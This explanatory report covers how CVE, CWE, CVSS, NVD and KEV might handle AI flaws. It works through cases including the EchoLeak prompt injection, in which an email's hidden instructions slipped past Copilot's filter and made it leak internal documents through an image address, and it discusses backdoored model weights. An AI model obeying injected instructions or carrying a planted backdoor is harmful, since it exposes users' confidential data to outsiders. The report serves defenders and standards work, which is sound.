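# Adapting cybersecurity vulnerability sharing to AI flaws and threats

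## How software vulnerabilities are named, described and shared

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an attacker do something the program's owner did not intend, such as reading private data or taking over the machine. Since 1999 the security industry has kept a public list of these mistakes, called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). The list has been joined by a vocabulary for types of mistake, a severity scale, a government database that matches mistakes to products, and a custom of telling a program's maker about a mistake before telling the public. The main purpose of these shared names is to let everyone refer to the same things in the same way, and rival companies and foreign governments do use them.

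Artificial intelligence (AI) systems run on software and have ordinary software vulnerabilities. They also have flaws that do not come from a faulty line of code. For example, a language model may follow an instruction that a stranger has hidden in the web page it is summarising. Security organisations are now working out whether existing tools can handle such flaws or whether AI needs its own. The answer depends largely on what information each tool requires, which the history of one ordinary bug shows fairly clearly.

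### One bug, from report to patch

On 29 November 2025, the researcher Lachlan Davidson reported a bug in React, a free toolkit for building websites. React lets code in a visitor's browser call functions on the site's server. The browser sends the call as a packet of data, which React unpacks on the server. Because the unpacking was unsafe, an attacker could send a specially built request, without logging in, and make the server run any code the attacker chose, according to React (2025).

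Davidson reported the bug privately through Meta's bug bounty, a scheme that rewards outsiders for reporting flaws. Meta's security staff confirmed it the next day and began work on a fix with the React team. They had a fix by 1 December and tested it with hosting companies and projects that build on React, while the hosts put temporary protections in place. On 3 December the React team released the repaired versions and announced the bug.

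In coordinated disclosure, the finder reports a flaw to those who can fix it before anyone makes it public. Nobody enforces a single version of the practice. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) leave the policy to each participant and list only common elements, including a reasonable attempt to reach the supplier, an embargo while the supplier prepares a fix, and an agreed date for going public. The embargo matters because attackers move quickly once it ends. Security Affairs' *U.S. CISA adds a Meta React Server Components flaw* reported that Amazon detected China-linked groups exploiting the React bug within hours of the announcement. A working public exploit began to circulate after about 30 hours, according to Davidson's *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025).

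The bug's public name is CVE-2025-55182. A CVE ID consists of a year and a serial number, and refers to one vulnerability in one product, or in several products that share the faulty code. MITRE, an American non-profit, runs the CVE Program and delegates much of the numbering to CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), organisations that may assign IDs within an agreed scope. Many are software makers that number the bugs in their own products. Meta is one, and the React record lists it under its old name, Facebook, Inc.

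The CNA with the closest claim to a product, often its supplier, gets the first chance to assign an ID. If a flaw is already public and that CNA declines or does not answer within 72 hours, a supervising organisation called a Root must decide whether a vulnerability exists, which is often disputed, and, if so, direct another CNA to assign an ID. The record needs only a prose description, at least one product, the type or cause of the flaw and a link to a public source. IDs are sometimes assigned by mistake. Next.js, a popular framework built on React, had received a separate ID for the same bug. The rules forbid a second ID for products that are vulnerable because they share code, and Fixed Intel (2025) lists the extra one as rejected.

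The rules recommend describing the type of flaw with a second MITRE list, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). Unlike a CVE ID, which identifies a single bug, a CWE entry describes a type of mistake that any number of bugs can share. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with the buffer overflow, the mistake of writing more data into a stretch of memory than it can hold, which occurs in many products. The React bug is an example of CWE-502, deserialization of untrusted data, which means unpacking data from an untrusted source without making sure that it is safe.

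React announced the bug with a severity of 10.0, the maximum on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The score is calculated from the answers to a set of standard questions. Some concern how difficult the attack is, based on whether it works over a network and whether it needs special conditions, a login or a click by the victim. Others concern whether the attacker can read data (confidentiality), alter it (integrity) or cut off access to it (availability). In version 3.1, each answer has a fixed value. The easiest possible attack contributes 3.9 points and the worst possible damage 5.9, for a total of 9.8. A bug scores higher only if the damage can spread beyond the vulnerable component. The basic calculation does not include how many machines run the product or whether anybody is attacking them.

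The record then goes to the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by NIST, the federal standards agency. According to NVD, an analyst "enriches" the record by sorting the references, assigning a weakness type, adding a CVSS score if it lacks one and listing the affected products in a standard format. A colleague then checks the result. NVD's *CVE-2025-55182* (2025) shows that, two days after the React announcement, NIST added CWE-502, four exact versions of React and a much longer list for Next.js. NIST (2026) has since announced that, from April 2026, it now enriches only priority records, such as those for software that the federal government uses, because the number of records is rising.

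The product list lets a scanner detect vulnerable software automatically. The scanner identifies the software versions an organisation is running and looks each one up. In an example from Spring and colleagues, it finds version 2.2.31 of the Apache web server, a lookup links that version to CVE-2017-9788, and the owner knows to upgrade. Likewise, the owner of a site running React 19.1.1 would know to upgrade to 19.1.2.

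If attackers use a bug, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) may also add it to its catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV). In early December 2026, 0dayNews' *CISA KEV Remediation Deadlines* counted 1,814 entries. According to CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, an entry needs a CVE ID, reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy. An attack on a decoy machine counts as exploitation, but a researcher's demonstration does not. Civilian federal agencies must deal with each entry by a set date, and CISA urges everyone else to do the same. CISA added the React bug on 5 December 2025 with a deadline of 26 December, which it soon moved up to 12 December. Mascellino's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* (2026) reports a later directive that requires agencies to patch by real-world risk rather than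 CVSS score.

The US government provides most of the funding for these systems. CISA sponsors the CVE Program through a contract with MITRE, worth $57.8 million according to The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE*. The contract also covers other vulnerability databases, according to CyberScoop's *CISA reverses course, extends MITRE CVE contract*, and CWE is one of those that MITRE maintains. Two federal agencies, NIST and CISA, run the NVD and the KEV catalogue respectively. CVSS, by contrast, belongs to the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), a global association whose members pay dues. CNAs take part voluntarily, and suppliers such as Meta run their own bug bounties.

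Nearly every step after the private report uses the CVE ID. Every NVD entry has one, scanners report flaws by ID, and CISA will not list an exploited flaw without one. Spring and colleagues argue that the IDs, more than the flaws themselves, determine what security teams work on. Researchers may know about a flaw that has no ID, yet it will produce no alert and no deadline for fixing it. Whether AI flaws get IDs can therefore affect whether security teams address them.

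### Attackers' methods and private warnings

CVE describes vulnerabilities, but defenders also need to know what attackers do, whether or not they exploit one. MITRE's ATT&CK is a free catalogue of attackers' behaviour in computer networks, drawn largely from reports of real intrusions. It groups techniques under tactics, which are the attacker's immediate goals, such as gaining entry or stealing data. One technique for gaining entry is sending an employee a fraudulent email. Another is exploiting an application that faces the internet (T1190), which includes attacks on the React bug. Defenders use technique numbers to compare incidents and to check which techniques their alarms would catch. Attackers can usually keep using a technique after any single bug is patched, so its entry stays useful. MITRE also has a similar catalogue for attacks on AI systems, called ATLAS.

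Companies use Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs) to share information that is too new or too embarrassing for a public list. Most ISACs serve a single industry, such as banking or electricity. A member under attack sends in details such as the internet addresses involved or the text of a fraudulent email. The centre's analysts check them, often remove the victim's name, and warn the other members. The American centres began with a 1998 presidential directive that encouraged critical infrastructure industries to set them up, and many rely on membership fees. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan recommended an ISAC for AI (Palo Alto Networks, *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI*, 2026).

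### The parts of an AI system and the attacks on them

An AI system has several parts. Training data is the text, images or records from which a model learns. Training turns this data into weights, often billions of numbers, which determine how the model responds to an input. A serving framework is the software that loads the weights and answers requests. The application built around it supplies the model with its instructions and gives people a way to use it. Many systems also have connected tools, such as an email account or a database, through which the model can act.

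The framework and the application are ordinary software, and the existing tools can handle ordinary bugs in them. *On Security Weaknesses and Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning Systems* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2024) counts 407 official vulnerabilities in TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning framework, by January 2023. Such bugs can go through every stage of the process, up to a listing in CISA's KEV catalogue. According to 0dayNews' *KEV Change Log*, CISA added a bug in MONAI Label, an AI tool for marking up medical images, in November 2026. It was a path traversal, an old type of mistake that lets an attacker reach files outside the intended folder.

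Other attacks target what a model has learned. Poisoning is tampering with training data or weights to corrupt the model. It can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger such as an odd phrase. Evasion leaves the model as it is and alters the input, for instance by changing a few pixels so that an image classifier misreads a road sign. In extraction, an attacker sends a model many queries and uses the answers to build a copy of it. In membership inference, an attacker works out whether a particular record, such as one patient's file, was in the training data.

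Language models have introduced two more types of attack, prompt injection and jailbreaks. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its developer or user. The text may be in an email or web page that the model reads during a task. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce output its safeguards should block, and it usually comes from the person who wants that output.

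Software bugs found by AI are a separate subject from flaws in AI systems. A buffer overflow that an AI tool finds in a web browser is an ordinary software bug and goes through the same process as Davidson's. Spring and colleagues distinguish "security for automated reasoning" from "automated reasoning for security". An AI vulnerability, meaning a flaw in an AI system that an attacker can exploit, falls under the former. Bugs found by AI are relevant to AI vulnerabilities only because they crowd the same lists.

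### What the system takes for granted

The React bug was an easy case because it fit four assumptions behind the system for sharing vulnerabilities. The bug was in a specific product with numbered versions, so a record could list the affected versions and a scanner could look for them. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers, however, can change the model without giving customers a new version number to check.

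The fault was also reproducible. Meta could confirm it within a day, presumably because the same request produced the same result each time. Language models generally generate text partly at random, so a jailbreak that works once may fail on the next try. The security company Palo Alto Networks says more broadly that most traditional security tools assume deterministic behaviour, while AI is probabilistic.

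The bug also had an owner. Davidson knew whom to tell, and Meta had the authority to assign the bug a number and the staff to fix it. By contrast, if someone poisons a public dataset that many developers train on, the dataset's publisher can withdraw the file but cannot repair the models. Each developer has part of the problem, and some may not know it.

The last assumption, that a patch will come, is held less strictly than the other three. Under CVE's rules, CNAs assign an ID whether or not a fix is available. CISA requires a clear remedy before it adds a flaw to its catalogue, but if a product can't be repaired, the remedy can be to remove it. Spring and colleagues distinguish a fix, which removes the vulnerable code or retires the system, from a mitigation, which only reduces the harm. When the flaw is a learned behaviour, there may be no vulnerable code to remove. A developer can retrain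 the model or filter its inputs, but either may only make the attack work less often without stopping it entirely.

Ordinary software sometimes breaks these assumptions too, and the system copes, but AI flaws may break them so often that it no longer can. One response is to add AI flaws to the existing lists, changing the rules and formats where necessary. Palo Alto Networks favours this, arguing that a new standard will spread fastest through infrastructure that companies already use. Another is to create a separate registry, with records designed around models and their behaviour. These records would not have to fit the product-and-version format, but at first no scanners or government deadlines would be tied to the registry. A third is to keep both and translate between them, so that an entry in an AI registry could point to a CVE ID where one exists, though somebody would have to keep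 the translation up to date. Different steps could use different approaches, since an AI flaw could fit comfortably under a CVE ID and still get a meaningless severity score.

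## Deciding whether an AI flaw counts as a vulnerability

An AI flaw gets a CVE ID only if a CNA decides that it is a vulnerability. The CVE Program's current rules define a vulnerability in two parts. The first covers weaknesses in a product that an attacker can exploit, "causing a negative impact to confidentiality, integrity, or availability". The second covers any circumstances or behaviour that let someone break a security policy, whether that policy is stated or merely understood.

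The second part matches the definition used by CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the disclosure of vulnerabilities. On its own, it is much wider than the first part because it requires neither a product nor a particular kind of harm. A security policy is any rule about what a system should allow, even an unwritten one, such as the rule that an AI office assistant should not send an employee's files to a stranger. Spring and colleagues, some of whom worked at CERT/CC, add that a vulnerability can come from a design decision or a change in the world as well as from a coding mistake. For example, stickers on a stop sign became a security problem for image classifiers only when people began to build self-driving cars.

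The rules do not make clear whether a flaw must satisfy both parts. This matters for AI because some flaws may satisfy only one. For example, a jailbreak might make a chatbot explain how to build a weapon. The developer's policy forbids the answer, so the second part might apply. But the attacker has not read, altered or cut off access to anyone's private data, so the first part probably does not.

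Some of the more detailed rules also affect how CNAs handle AI. A CNA may not assign or refuse an ID solely because the technology is AI. CVE Board members discussed this principle in *Expected Impact of the CNA Rules 4.0*, an episode of the CVE Program's podcast, We Speak CVE. If the supplier regards something as a vulnerability in its product, other CNAs should agree. A CNA that still cannot decide after a reasonable effort should assign an ID, so that people have a name for the problem. But CNAs should generally not count it as a vulnerability when someone gets past an "inherently imperfect" defence, such as a detector that everyone expects to miss some attacks.

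### NVIDIA's case for leaving models out

NVIDIA, which makes chips and software for running AI models, wants CNAs not to assign IDs to the models themselves. Its paper *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* sorts the IDs that people propose for models into three categories. Some describe bugs in the framework or application around the model, and NVIDIA thinks these IDs should be assigned to that software instead. Others describe tampering with weights, datasets or the places that store them, which NVIDIA would leave mostly to supply chain security, such as checks on where a file came from. The rest describe statistical behaviour, such as memorising training data or misreading a doctored image. NVIDIA does not consider that behaviour a vulnerability and expects application developers to guard against it.

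The argument relies on an analogy between AI models and databases. In a blind SQL injection, an attacker sends a website specially written queries and extracts its database one bit at a time. The database answers the queries as its makers intended, and the website is at fault for passing them on. In NVIDIA's view, if someone copies a model by querying it, for instance, the application is likewise at fault for allowing too many queries or returning too much detail with each answer.

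For any suggested ID, NVIDIA proposes asking whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is specific to this model, so that an ID would help users find and fix it. NVIDIA thinks the answer to both is almost always no, because anyone with unrestricted access to any model can try to extract it, fool it or work out what was in its training data, and an ID on one model would only restate this.

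The exception is deliberate poisoning that plants a backdoor, because the poisoned weights are a particular file with a reproducible fault that other models do not share. NVIDIA accepts that such a file may warrant an ID, though it thinks supply chain checks will often work better.

The second question is a good one because an ID that applies equally to every model would not help anyone decide what to replace. The first is weaker because it depends heavily on what "intended function" means. A model can hardly ever fail if its function is to calculate an output from its weights, but it can fail quite often if its function is to answer customers without revealing their records. NVIDIA also describes CVE's definition only in terms of confidentiality, integrity and availability, leaving out the part about violating a policy, which best fits a model doing something its developer has forbidden.

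Critics reply that NVIDIA's approach would leave many harmful models and datasets without an identifier. Zafran's *No CVE, No Problem* argues that the lack of CVE-like identifiers for AI problems delays fixes. Supply chain checks only partly solve this problem. A digital signature can confirm that a dataset is the one its publisher released, but it does not provide a way to alert earlier users if someone later discovers that the dataset was poisoned. Publishing a warning under a shared identifier, which would not have to be a CVE ID, could alert them, but only if they know which datasets went into their models.

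Both sides have money at stake. NVIDIA publishes models as well as frameworks. Under its proposal, it would remain responsible for the frameworks but would not have to assign CVE numbers to most complaints about the models. Zafran sells security software. HiddenLayer (2023), which sells protection for AI models, announced that it had become a CNA to help secure AI. A long public list of model flaws would presumably help its business.

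### Two early cases and a thought experiment

CNAs had to consider machine-learning flaws well before chatbots became popular. CVE-2019-20634 concerns an email filter from the security company Proofpoint that scored messages with a machine-learning classifier and wrote the scores into the message headers. Two researchers collected enough scores to train a copy of the classifier, then studied the copy to learn what kind of email the real filter would let through. The attack combined extraction with evasion. NVIDIA's approach could accommodate this flaw because the record names a product and Proofpoint could stop revealing the scores.

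In 2020 CERT/CC published a note about classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model's weights little by little to reduce its errors. An attacker can alter the input to such a classifier so that it gives a wrong answer of the attacker's choosing. The note therefore described a whole class of systems from many suppliers. CERT/CC gave it an internal number, VU#425163, but no CVE ID.

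Spring and colleagues used the note for a thought experiment about what would happen if flaws in machine learning got CVE IDs. They applied the rules then in force, which were looser than today's and didn't strictly define a vulnerability. The first rule relied on the product's owner to recognise the flaw, but gradient descent has no owner. The next rule covered flaws that violated the product's security policy. They suggested that an acceptable error rate could serve as the policy, since an attacker who feeds a classifier rare inputs can push its errors above that rate. Another rule let CNAs count a flaw that had a negative impact, which seemed likely in at least some of the systems concerned.

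They then had to decide how many IDs to assign. If developers can use a shared method safely, each product that uses it unsafely gets its own ID. If the method can't be used safely, one ID covers all the products. The current rules keep this distinction. Computer arithmetic with decimals has known errors, but programmers know how to handle them, so each product that mishandles them gets a separate ID. By contrast, MD5, an old method of computing a short fingerprint of a file, is itself broken and has its own ID, CVE-2004-2761. The authors knew of no safe way to train a model by gradient descent, so the rules pointed to a single ID for the entire class.

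Several of the authors and CERT/CC's analysts were nevertheless uncomfortable with that result. They thought the problem was better described as a type of weakness, which belongs in CWE. No supplier was responsible for a fix, and some of the affected models never receive input from an attacker. Many organisations also require staff to promptly fix anything with a CVE ID, but the only known remedy was to add layers of protection around the model. The paper leaves open whether the rules or the analysts' intuitions should change.

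A second experiment assigned IDs to individual trained models, using the example of a T-shirt pattern that other researchers had designed to hide its wearer from two widely used systems for detecting people in images. A trained model is more like an ordinary product than an algorithm is, because it has versions and may stay in use for years. Advice about it can also be more specific, such as switching to infrared cameras, which a printed pattern would not easily fool. However, an attacker who understood a model's defences could defeat any trained model known at the time. Every new model would therefore have unresolved IDs from the day it was released, and researchers might stop sharing models if they thought an ID reflected badly on their work.

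The paper predicted at most several hundred such IDs a year. That estimate now looks low because developers publish many more models. The paper also warned that the IDs might have no practical effect, because security teams had no easy way to tell which of their systems contained a given model.

One of their examples complicates NVIDIA's claim that the remedy lies outside the model. CVE-2019-8760 was assigned to a flaw in Apple's Face ID login system, and Apple fixed it by "improving Face ID machine learning models". An ID assigned to an application can therefore work even when the fault is in what a model has learned, if one supplier controls both the application and the model.

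### The CVE Program's draft playbook

The program began working on its own answer in 2024. After a session on AI at its annual conference, the CVE Board (2024), which approves the program's rules, agreed in June to set up a temporary working group. The group grew out of a few extra meetings, and by August one Board member had asked whether the Board should have voted on it first. It had a charter and a chair by the end of October, according to the CVE Board.

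The CVE Board started with basic questions. In August 2024, it noted that a bug in an AI tool seemed straightforward, but asked whether it was a vulnerability if the tool gave poor answers, or if a company used a model trained on medical conditions for business decisions. The Board also asked how to record versions of a service that its supplier updates every day, a problem similar to one the CVE program already had with cloud services.

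By December the group had 30 members and had designed a survey on what is "CVE-able" in AI. One member of the CVE Board wanted guidance urgently, fearing that outside organisations would otherwise decide inconsistently what CVE covers. In January 2025 the group reported "surprisingly mixed results" to the CVE Board (2025). Members disagreed about which specific cases they would assign an ID to. The group was also still trying to agree on terms for the parts of an AI system, including the difference between a model and a system.

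The group then started on a playbook for CNAs. It planned to review a first draft on 12 May 2025, along with a proposal for AI tags on CVE records, according to the CVE Board. Later board minutes list 7 July as the new expected date for the draft. In the meantime, the group collected a sample of existing AI-related CVEs to share with the people responsible for CWE and CVSS.

The draft playbook reached the CVE Board on 1 October 2025. It was meant for organisations that release products containing AI, and it focused on prompt injection and bugs in loading model files. The group emphasised that most problems arise in applications of models rather than in the models themselves, which is close to NVIDIA's position. Board members asked for precise guidance on distinguishing a vulnerability from a weakness or an exploit. They had not decided whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a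 blog post.

The program does not appear to have published it since. Its August 2026 rules still have no separate test for AI flaws. The CVE Program (2026) held a public forum on AI in July, but the subject was ordinary bugs found with AI.

CNAs can therefore still reach opposite conclusions about the same flaw. In January 2026 the CVE Board reviewed a dispute in which one CNA did not consider an issue a vulnerability but another published a record for it. Some participants said such decisions are especially difficult when the guidance does not clearly cover the situation.

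### What CNAs and suppliers accept in practice

Even without a playbook, CNAs have assigned CVE IDs to a fair number of AI flaws. *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) examined about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025. Language models sorted the records using an actor-critic system, in which one part proposes a label and another checks it. The labels were "Non-AI", "AI Supply Chain" for traditional vulnerabilities in the software and components behind AI, and "Adversarial AI" for attacks on AI itself. The system then matched the adversarial records to a NIST list of attack types.

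About 1.57 percent of the records, or roughly 2,000, concerned AI. Two-thirds of these were in the supply chain group (1.05 percent of all records), and the rest were in the adversarial group (0.52 percent, or nearly 670 records). Disclosures of adversarial flaws increased from 2024, although some of NIST's attack types remained underrepresented.

These results fit the working group's view that most AI flaws are found in the surrounding software, but they cannot prove it. The data exclude any flaw that a CNA refused to number, so they reflect CNAs' decisions as well as the flaws that exist. The adversarial share is also small enough for modest labelling errors to distort it. If the system had wrongly labelled one in 200 ordinary records as adversarial, those errors would account for nearly the whole adversarial group.

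Suppliers' bug bounty policies give a better idea of which reports suppliers reject. For *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), Piao, Li and Woods collected the policies of 264 companies with substantial AI products and found that 36 percent had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities. Only 48 companies (18 percent) mentioned AI flaws in their policies, compared with about half of the companies that provide models.

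The authors then counted how often a policy that named a type of flaw accepted reports of it.

| Type of flaw | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreak | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements by a model) | 1 | 6 |

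The numbers are small, but the pattern is fairly consistent. Suppliers readily accept a flaw as a vulnerability when it causes a harm they already recognise, such as a stranger reading a customer's data or a competitor copying a valuable model. They are much less willing to do so when the harm is in what the model says.

Suppliers' reasons for excluding AI reports resemble the assumptions behind CVE. Piao and colleagues found eight suppliers that excluded such reports for lack of demonstrable impact and seven that described the behaviour as expected. Five objected that the results were not reproducible, and two said they could not patch the flaw. Google explained that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing jailbreaks entirely may be infeasible.

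Paying a bounty for a flaw and assigning it a CVE ID are separate decisions. A supplier may pay for a report without assigning an ID, and some suppliers exclude AI problems from rewards but accept reports of them through another channel. Still, a supplier that is a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) makes the first decision on whether flaws in its own products get IDs. It is unlikely to assign IDs to jailbreaks if it does not regard them as security flaws when researchers report them.

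### Four cases under the current rules

The first case is an ordinary software bug in an AI framework. Developers use PyTorch to build and run models, which they often share as pickle files. These files can contain code that runs when a program opens them, so PyTorch offered a safer option that was supposed to load only the model's weights. In April 2025, its maintainers disclosed that a malicious file could still run code with this option on. The flaw, CVE-2025-32434, affected versions up to 2.5.1, and version 2.6.0 fixed it.

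This flaw meets both parts of the definition. An attacker who can run code can read, alter or delete data, and the safer option amounted to an explicit security policy. The product has numbered versions and a single fix, so the flaw gets one ID. The malicious model file does not get one because CNAs are not allowed to treat general-purpose malicious code as a vulnerability. NVIDIA would also assign the ID to the framework. The decision might have been harder if the flaw had affected only the ordinary loading option, since PyTorch already warned users not to open untrusted files that way, and CNAs may decline to assign IDs to the risks of a well-documented and widely known default setting.

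EchoLeak, the second case, was a prompt injection in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their organisation's emails and files. In June 2025 researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, described how an outsider could steal information by sending an employee one email. The email contained instructions for Copilot, worded as if they were meant for the employee so that Microsoft's filter for prompt injections would miss them. When the employee later asked about a related subject, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents, followed the instructions and put confidential details into the web address of an image. The employee's browser sent those details to the attacker when it tried to fetch the image, without the employee having to click on anything.

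The attack got past a filter for prompt injections and let an outsider obtain internal documents, which harms confidentiality and violates a policy that any employer would take for granted. Microsoft agreed that it was a vulnerability, rated it critical and published it as CVE-2025-32711. A CNA that looked only at the filter might have refused an ID, because such a filter is an imperfect defence that people will sometimes get past.

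Microsoft had by then repaired Copilot on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. That does not rule out a CVE ID either. CNAs should disclose and assign IDs to flaws that could cause significant harm, and the CVE rules provide a tag for products that exist only as hosted services. Microsoft had announced in June 2024 that it would publish CVEs for cloud flaws that require no action from customers, and Google followed, according to the CVE Board.

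The ID belongs to Copilot, as NVIDIA would prefer. The repair closed one route by which data could leave, but it did not stop language models in general from following instructions in the text they read. If there is no safe way to let a model read untrusted text, the rule on shared methods seems to require a single ID for all prompt injection, as with gradient descent. If developers can make it safe, each vulnerable application needs its own ID. CNAs that are unsure should assign separate IDs, which is also more useful because it gives each supplier something specific to repair.

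The third case is a jailbreak that works on models from several companies. The affected products are easy to name, but the harm is harder to establish, because usually only the person who sends the request receives the answer, and nobody else's data or service is affected. A developer's ban on certain answers might count as a security policy under the second part of the definition. But the rule on imperfect defences is a strong reason not to count the jailbreak as a vulnerability, since developers generally expect a model's trained refusals to fail sometimes.

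Most jailbreaks would therefore get no CVE ID under the current rules. A CNA could still assign one if the jailbreak showed that a safeguard is fundamentally ineffective, or if it depended on a specific bug in the software that applies the safeguard. A CNA could also assign one if the jailbreak let someone misuse an assistant's connected tools to read another person's files, as it would for any other unauthorised access. Other jailbreaks are flaws but not CVE vulnerabilities, which is one reason some reporting schemes use the wider term "flaw".

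The last case is a backdoored weight file. Suppose an attacker alters a popular model's weights so that a certain phrase triggers harmful behaviour, then replaces the original file in a public library. The rules allow CNAs to assign CVE IDs to products that someone has modified to be malicious, but do not require it. A precedent in ordinary software is CVE-2024-3094, the ID for a backdoor hidden in the compression tool XZ Utils. The altered model would also pass NVIDIA's second question, because the fault is specific to one file, which users can delete once they learn of it.

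The case for a CVE ID is weaker if the attacker built the model to be harmful from the start. The model might count as deliberately malicious code, which CNAs are not allowed to give IDs, and there would be no honest supplier to contact. A research CNA such as HiddenLayer could assign an ID to an altered model if the model fell within its agreed scope and no other CNA was better placed to assign it.

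Developers often fine-tune a published model for their own purposes, and a backdoor in the original may or may not survive. The rules require products that are vulnerable because they share code to share an ID, but do not explain whether weights count as code. If weights do count, one ID could cover the original model and every affected model derived from it, though someone would have to test each one.

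The question is harder still when the poisoned data is in a public dataset, since each developer has to repair its own model. Assigning an ID to each model could produce many records that never mention the dataset, while assigning one to the dataset would give developers a single warning to look for. Spring and colleagues left open whether training data could be given a CVE ID, and the current rules don't provide for it.

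## Classifying the underlying weakness

Users of a product learn from a CVE ID that they have something to fix. The ID is of little use to developers of other products who want to avoid the same mistake. They need a name for the type of mistake, which CWE supplies. A CWE entry describes how a type of weakness gets into a product, what damage it can do, how to test for it and how to prevent it, often with short examples of bad and corrected code.

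Source code scanners also commonly label each finding with the CWE number for its type of weakness, so that a team can look up the remedy and compare results between tools. Robust Intelligence's *Leveraging Hardened Cybersecurity Frameworks for AI Security through the Common Weakness Enumeration* (2024) argues that engineers can use CWE entries to remove AI weaknesses during design, before they become vulnerabilities that are expensive to repair. The company sold AI security and helped lead CWE's AI working group, so it had an interest in the scheme, but people make the same argument for classifying mistakes in any software.

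The benefit of classifying a flaw depends on picking the right weakness type. Suppose an AI assistant deletes a customer's files because of an instruction hidden in an email. If the CNA records only a failure to clean up the model's input, other developers may add an input filter but miss the more useful lesson that the assistant should have asked before deleting anything.

### How a new type enters the list

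MITRE takes proposals for new weakness types through a public GitHub repository. Robust Intelligence says the AI working group, whose members come from industry and government, discusses whether a proposal describes a weakness within CWE's scope. If it does, the group writes up the weakness in CWE's standard format, and MITRE publishes it in a new release of the list.

The time this takes varies a lot. The group submitted CWE-1426, on unchecked output from generative AI, on 2 July 2024, and MITRE published it two weeks later. According to a note in MITRE's *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output*, the project's leaders and many of the group's members preferred to publish quickly and add to the entry later.

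Prompt injection took longer. Contributors proposed text about it in March and August 2023, and Max Rattray of the security company Praetorian submitted what became CWE-1427 in June 2024. This history comes from *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page in a database run by CIRCL, Luxembourg's incident response centre. MITRE (2024) released the entry in November 2024, nearly 20 months after the first proposal. The newest AI entry, CWE-1434, took more than 14 months, including regular subgroup meetings from February to August 2025.

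### The four AI entries

In April 2026 MITRE gathered the weakness types most relevant to AI developers on one page, *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*. Thirteen of the 17 are ordinary types that often occur in AI products, such as path traversal and missing authorization. They include CWE-502, which fits both the React bug and the PyTorch flaw. The other four are the only ones specific to AI among the 956 weaknesses in the full CWE list.

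CWE arranges its entries in a hierarchy. Pillars are the most abstract, followed by classes, bases and variants. MITRE prefers that people label actual vulnerabilities with the more specific entries, because these include practical advice on detection and prevention.

CWE-1039, the oldest of the four, covers evasion. A product with this weakness uses machine learning or a similar method to recognise inputs such as images or sounds, and does not properly handle inputs that someone has altered so that it misidentifies them. The entry is a class, so it is fairly abstract. In 2020, CERT/CC's analysts thought the flaw in gradient descent belonged in CWE, and this entry is close to what they wanted. But its definition does not specify how much resistance to altered inputs is enough, which matters because attackers could fool every trained model that Spring and colleagues knew of.

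CWE-1426 covers products that use generative AI and do not adequately check its output. An example is a chat program that displays a model's answer in a web page without first removing any code from it. CWE-1426 is a base-level entry directly under the pillar CWE-707, Improper Neutralization. Neutralising text means ensuring that the next component cannot interpret it as a command.

MITRE discourages CNAs from using CWE-1426 for actual vulnerabilities because it expects to revise the entry and fears that people will apply it to any problem with a model's output. It also warns that prompt injection is an attack that works against many weaknesses, and suggests looking for an older weakness type first. For instance, if a product runs a model's output as code, the better label is CWE-94, Code Injection.

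CWE-1427 covers prompt injection. It describes a product that builds a language model's prompt partly from outside data, in a way that keeps the model from distinguishing user input from the developer's instructions. The entry is a base-level weakness under CWE-77 (Command Injection), and MITRE allows CNAs to use it.

It is harder to tell what CWE-1427 excludes. According to its guidance, a jailbreak or an indirect prompt injection, in which the instructions arrive through a third party's web page or document, may have a different root cause. Yet under its longer description, developers should treat outside sources such as Wikipedia as potentially malicious. An analyst could therefore cite the description to classify an attack like EchoLeak as CWE-1427, or cite the guidance to leave it out.

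The last entry, CWE-1434, is MITRE's *Insecure Setting of Generative AI/ML Model Inference Parameters*. Its example is a coding assistant whose "temperature", which controls how random its output is, can range from 0 to 2. At 1.5, the assistant becomes much more likely to recommend software packages that do not exist. An attacker who predicts one of the invented names can publish a malicious package under it and wait for users to install it. Lowering the temperature to 0.2 reduces the risk but does not remove it.

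CWE-1434 is a base-level weakness with two parents, CWE-440 (Expected Behavior Violation) and CWE-665 (Improper Initialization). Its definition depends on an "unacceptably high rate" of errors but gives no threshold. MITRE adds that nobody can work out the best temperature in advance, so a developer has to find it by testing.

None of the four entries describes poisoned training data, a copied model or membership inference, so analysts would have to use an ordinary CWE type. CWE-506, Embedded Malicious Code, might suit a backdoor. CWE-799, which covers failure to limit how often someone can interact with a product, might suit model extraction. That choice would be consistent with NVIDIA's view that the application is at fault for allowing too many queries.

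As of April 2026, MITRE still found it hard to distinguish common attacks on AI from the weaknesses they exploit, partly because researchers had concentrated on the attacks.

### Two prompt injection records

GitLab, a platform for storing and reviewing code, published CVE-2026-96893 in October 2026. According to GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a logged-in user could insert specially written content into the instructions of GitLab's AI agent, which might then run commands that GitLab would attribute to someone else. A GitLab employee found the flaw, and the company fixed it in versions 19.2.8, 19.3.5 and 19.4.2.

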